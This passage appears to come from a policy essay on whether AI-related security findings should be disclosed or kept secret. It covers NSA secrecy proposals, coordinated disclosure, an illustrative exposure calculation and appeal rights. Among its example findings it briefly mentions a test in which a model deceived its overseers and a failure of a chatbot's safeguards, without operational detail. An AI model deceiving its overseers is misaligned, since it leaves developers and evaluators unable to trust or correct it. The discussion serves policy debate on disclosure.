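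The main dispute is over how soon someone else will find the flaw. Christopher Soghoian, the security expert who criticised the NSA's silence, told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Altman accepts much of this. Kitson quotes him as expecting "lots of models around the world" to become very good at mathematics and find serious flaws in current encryption.

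Past secrets lasted for very different lengths of time. Two flu laboratories made similar viruses at almost the same time, while outsiders took four years to rediscover RSA. People did that work by hand, but a company can now run thousands of copies of an AI model at once. Rediscovery is probably faster now, but nobody has measured it.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that the monopoly doesn't have to be permanent. A bank needs the flaw to stay hidden only until it has replaced the cipher. This argument is good for encryption, where replacements already exist, but much weaker for a chatbot's safeguards, because developers have no tested replacement and the repair may depend on outside researchers studying the attack.

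Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, worries instead that the government may be wrong or have its own reasons for silence. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious weakness in the government's own Clipper system, and that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST withdrew part of that standard after leaked documents exposed the NSA's role in 2013. An agency that reads other people's messages can't be a neutral judge of which flaws to keep quiet about. The NSA's December warning counts in its favour, though the two companies already knew about the weaknesses and might have disclosed them anyway.

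Publication has its own weakness, because publishing the details of a flaw mostly helps attackers if nobody has time to fix it. Hall and colleagues cite Bruce Schneier's caveat that open software is safer only if people study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. Runtime's *Anthropic*, a news article about one of that company's models, reports that the system for reporting software flaws was already struggling with the volume of new software and a shortage of money.

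### Who needs to see each result

The four example findings from the legal analysis call for action from different people, who need different amounts of detail.

| Finding | Who could act on it | What they need to see | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure | The developer, and rivals whose models may share the flaw | The attack itself | Rivals leave the same hole open |
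| Deception result | The developer, customers, outside evaluators and legislators | How the test worked and how often the model deceived people | People trust the model with work it shouldn't do |
| Training method | Other developers, and officials who set rules by computing power | Officials need only the size of the saving | The rules miss smaller training runs that produce equally able models |
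| Cipher weakness | Anyone who runs software that uses the cipher | Which cipher to replace and how soon | They keep using it, or replace the wrong thing |

The deception result has the widest audience and is the least useful to an attacker, so the case for hiding it is very weak. If only the developer and a government agency know about it, outside evaluators can't check whether the test was sound or whether a later model has the same problem. Legislators would be voting on AI rules without knowing that an experiment had demonstrated a previously theoretical risk. Capability findings can matter to legislators too. A law that covers only large training runs will stop working if training becomes ten times cheaper, so someone has to tell them if that happens.

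The cipher weakness shows how people act on incomplete information. Kitson reports that Google said it would stop recognising certificates based on P-256, a common form of elliptic curve cryptography, from mid-March. Three days later, the foundation behind the Ethereum cryptocurrency told users of a service called Tornado Cash to withdraw their money because of an alert about a different elliptic curve. Neither announcement established that the secret weaknesses affected those systems, and small organisations without Google's experts had to guess.

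Foreign researchers would lose access first. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and Geo News reports that the NSA's proposed rules would require these companies to seek exemptions or keep key research to American staff. Judging by what happened in the First World War, the effect on science could be serious. A government could limit the damage by giving security clearances to researchers from allied countries, but that would still leave out Chinese developers. People outside China also use their models, and the developers can't repair a safeguard if nobody tells them it fails.

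### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Rivals will find it on their own in *R* months. Defenders will fix it in *F* months if everyone knows about it, or in *G* months if the researcher tells only a selected group. *G* is longer than *F* because fewer people work on the fix and some of those who need the fix don't hear about it. The exposed time is the number of months in which someone hostile knows about the flaw and the fix isn't ready.

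If the researcher publishes at once, attackers know immediately, and the exposure lasts for *F*, the time a public repair takes. If he tells only the selected group, the repair takes *G* and rivals rediscover the flaw after *R*, so the exposure lasts for *G* − *R*, or zero if the fix comes first. Selective disclosure is therefore better whenever *R* is greater than *G* − *F*, meaning rediscovery takes longer than the extra time secrecy adds to the repair.

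A third choice is to tell the selected group first and publish after *D* months. By then the group has done a fraction *D*/*G* of the work, and everyone together finishes the rest in *F* × (1 − *D*/*G*) months. The numbers below are invented. Both columns use *F* = 4 and *G* = 12 and differ only in the time to rediscovery.

| Policy | Exposed months if rivals are slow (*R* = 18) | Exposed months if rivals are quick (*R* = 3) |
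|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 4 | 4 |
| Tell a selected group, publish after 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| Tell a selected group, publish after 6 months | 2 | 5 |
| Tell a selected group, never publish | 0 | 9 |
| Tell no defenders | No limit, from month 18 | No limit, from month 3 |

Secrecy gives complete protection against slow rivals, but with quick ones it more than doubles the exposed time compared with immediate publication. The two policies give the same exposed time when *R* is eight months. A three-month delay beats immediate publication in both columns. In this model, the best time to publish an unfixed flaw is just as a rival finds it, but the researcher won't know when that is. The 90-day estimate of China's lag might suggest an *R* of about three months, but it describes the models' general ability. To find a particular flaw, a rival still has to look in the right place and use enough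 computing power there.

The calculation also treats every exposed month as equally bad, which favours openness. After publication, any criminal can try the attack, whereas a rival who quietly rediscovers it may be a single spy agency. If a month of exposure after publication does three times as much harm as a month of exposure to a quiet rival, publishing at once scores 12 against 9 for permanent secrecy, and secrecy wins even with quick rivals. In favour of openness, a leak or theft would shorten *R*, and no repair protects encrypted messages that an adversary has already collected.

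The calculation is different for the other kinds of finding. A model that deceives its overseers does harm whether or not a rival knows about it, so *R* drops out. The exposed time is *F* (4 months) with openness and *G* (12 months) with secrecy, so openness is better as long as it speeds up the repair. A training method has nothing to fix, so *F* and *G* don't apply. Secrecy keeps the method from rivals for *R* months, but it also prevents other researchers from building on it during that time.

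### Designs between openness and secrecy

The three-month row is a simple version of coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, waits for a repair, and then publishes. Anthropic did something similar with a model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Runtime, it let selected partners study how the model might affect their security and said it would report the first findings to the public after 90 days. Delay suits the safeguard failure and the cipher weakness, but it makes little sense for the deception result, because that result gives attackers nothing to exploit and delay leaves users uninformed.

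Someone also has to choose who hears about a finding first. Officials could not make that choice for the H5N1 papers in 2012. For an AI flaw, the list would include at least every developer with a similar model. Some of those developers are foreign, and others publish their models' weights and can't recall them.

Publishing a result without its methods, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement, avoids the problem of choosing. But once rivals know that a flaw exists, they know that searching for it is worthwhile, which probably shortens *R*. They may also get clues about where to look from the defenders' precautions.

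Outsiders also have to take the description of the weaknesses the companies kept back on trust, because no independent cryptographer can publicly assess them. By contrast, Anthropic published its separate results on lattices in full on 30 November. Within days Goldwasser could explain that they were no emergency, because the new attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use.

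Cleared reviewers could partly fill that gap. A panel that had seen the evidence could say whether the companies had described the danger fairly, even if it couldn't say why. But VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models. If so, a panel drawn from government would depend on the agency whose neutrality is in doubt. Outside experts would help, but many of the best are foreign, and those who accepted clearances would have to be careful about their own later work.

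An agency that can renew its own secrecy orders usually does, so expiry dates are easy to defeat. For AI findings, someone else would have to approve any extension. The secrecy term should probably be short for a flaw that many laboratories are likely to find. A capability finding could justify a longer term, although a method that rivals already use is no longer worth hiding.

An independent appeal to a judge or a mixed panel could be more impartial than an agency's review of its own orders. The judge or panel would need to be able to hear technical experts and rule within days, because a slow appeal would be useless in a field where a result can be out of date in months.

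An appeal also requires someone who wants the result published. A company whose model has deceived its overseers may welcome an order to keep quiet, and its customers can't appeal against an order they have never heard of. So the researchers who made the finding, including outside testers and the company's employees, would need the right to appeal and protection from dismissal for using it.
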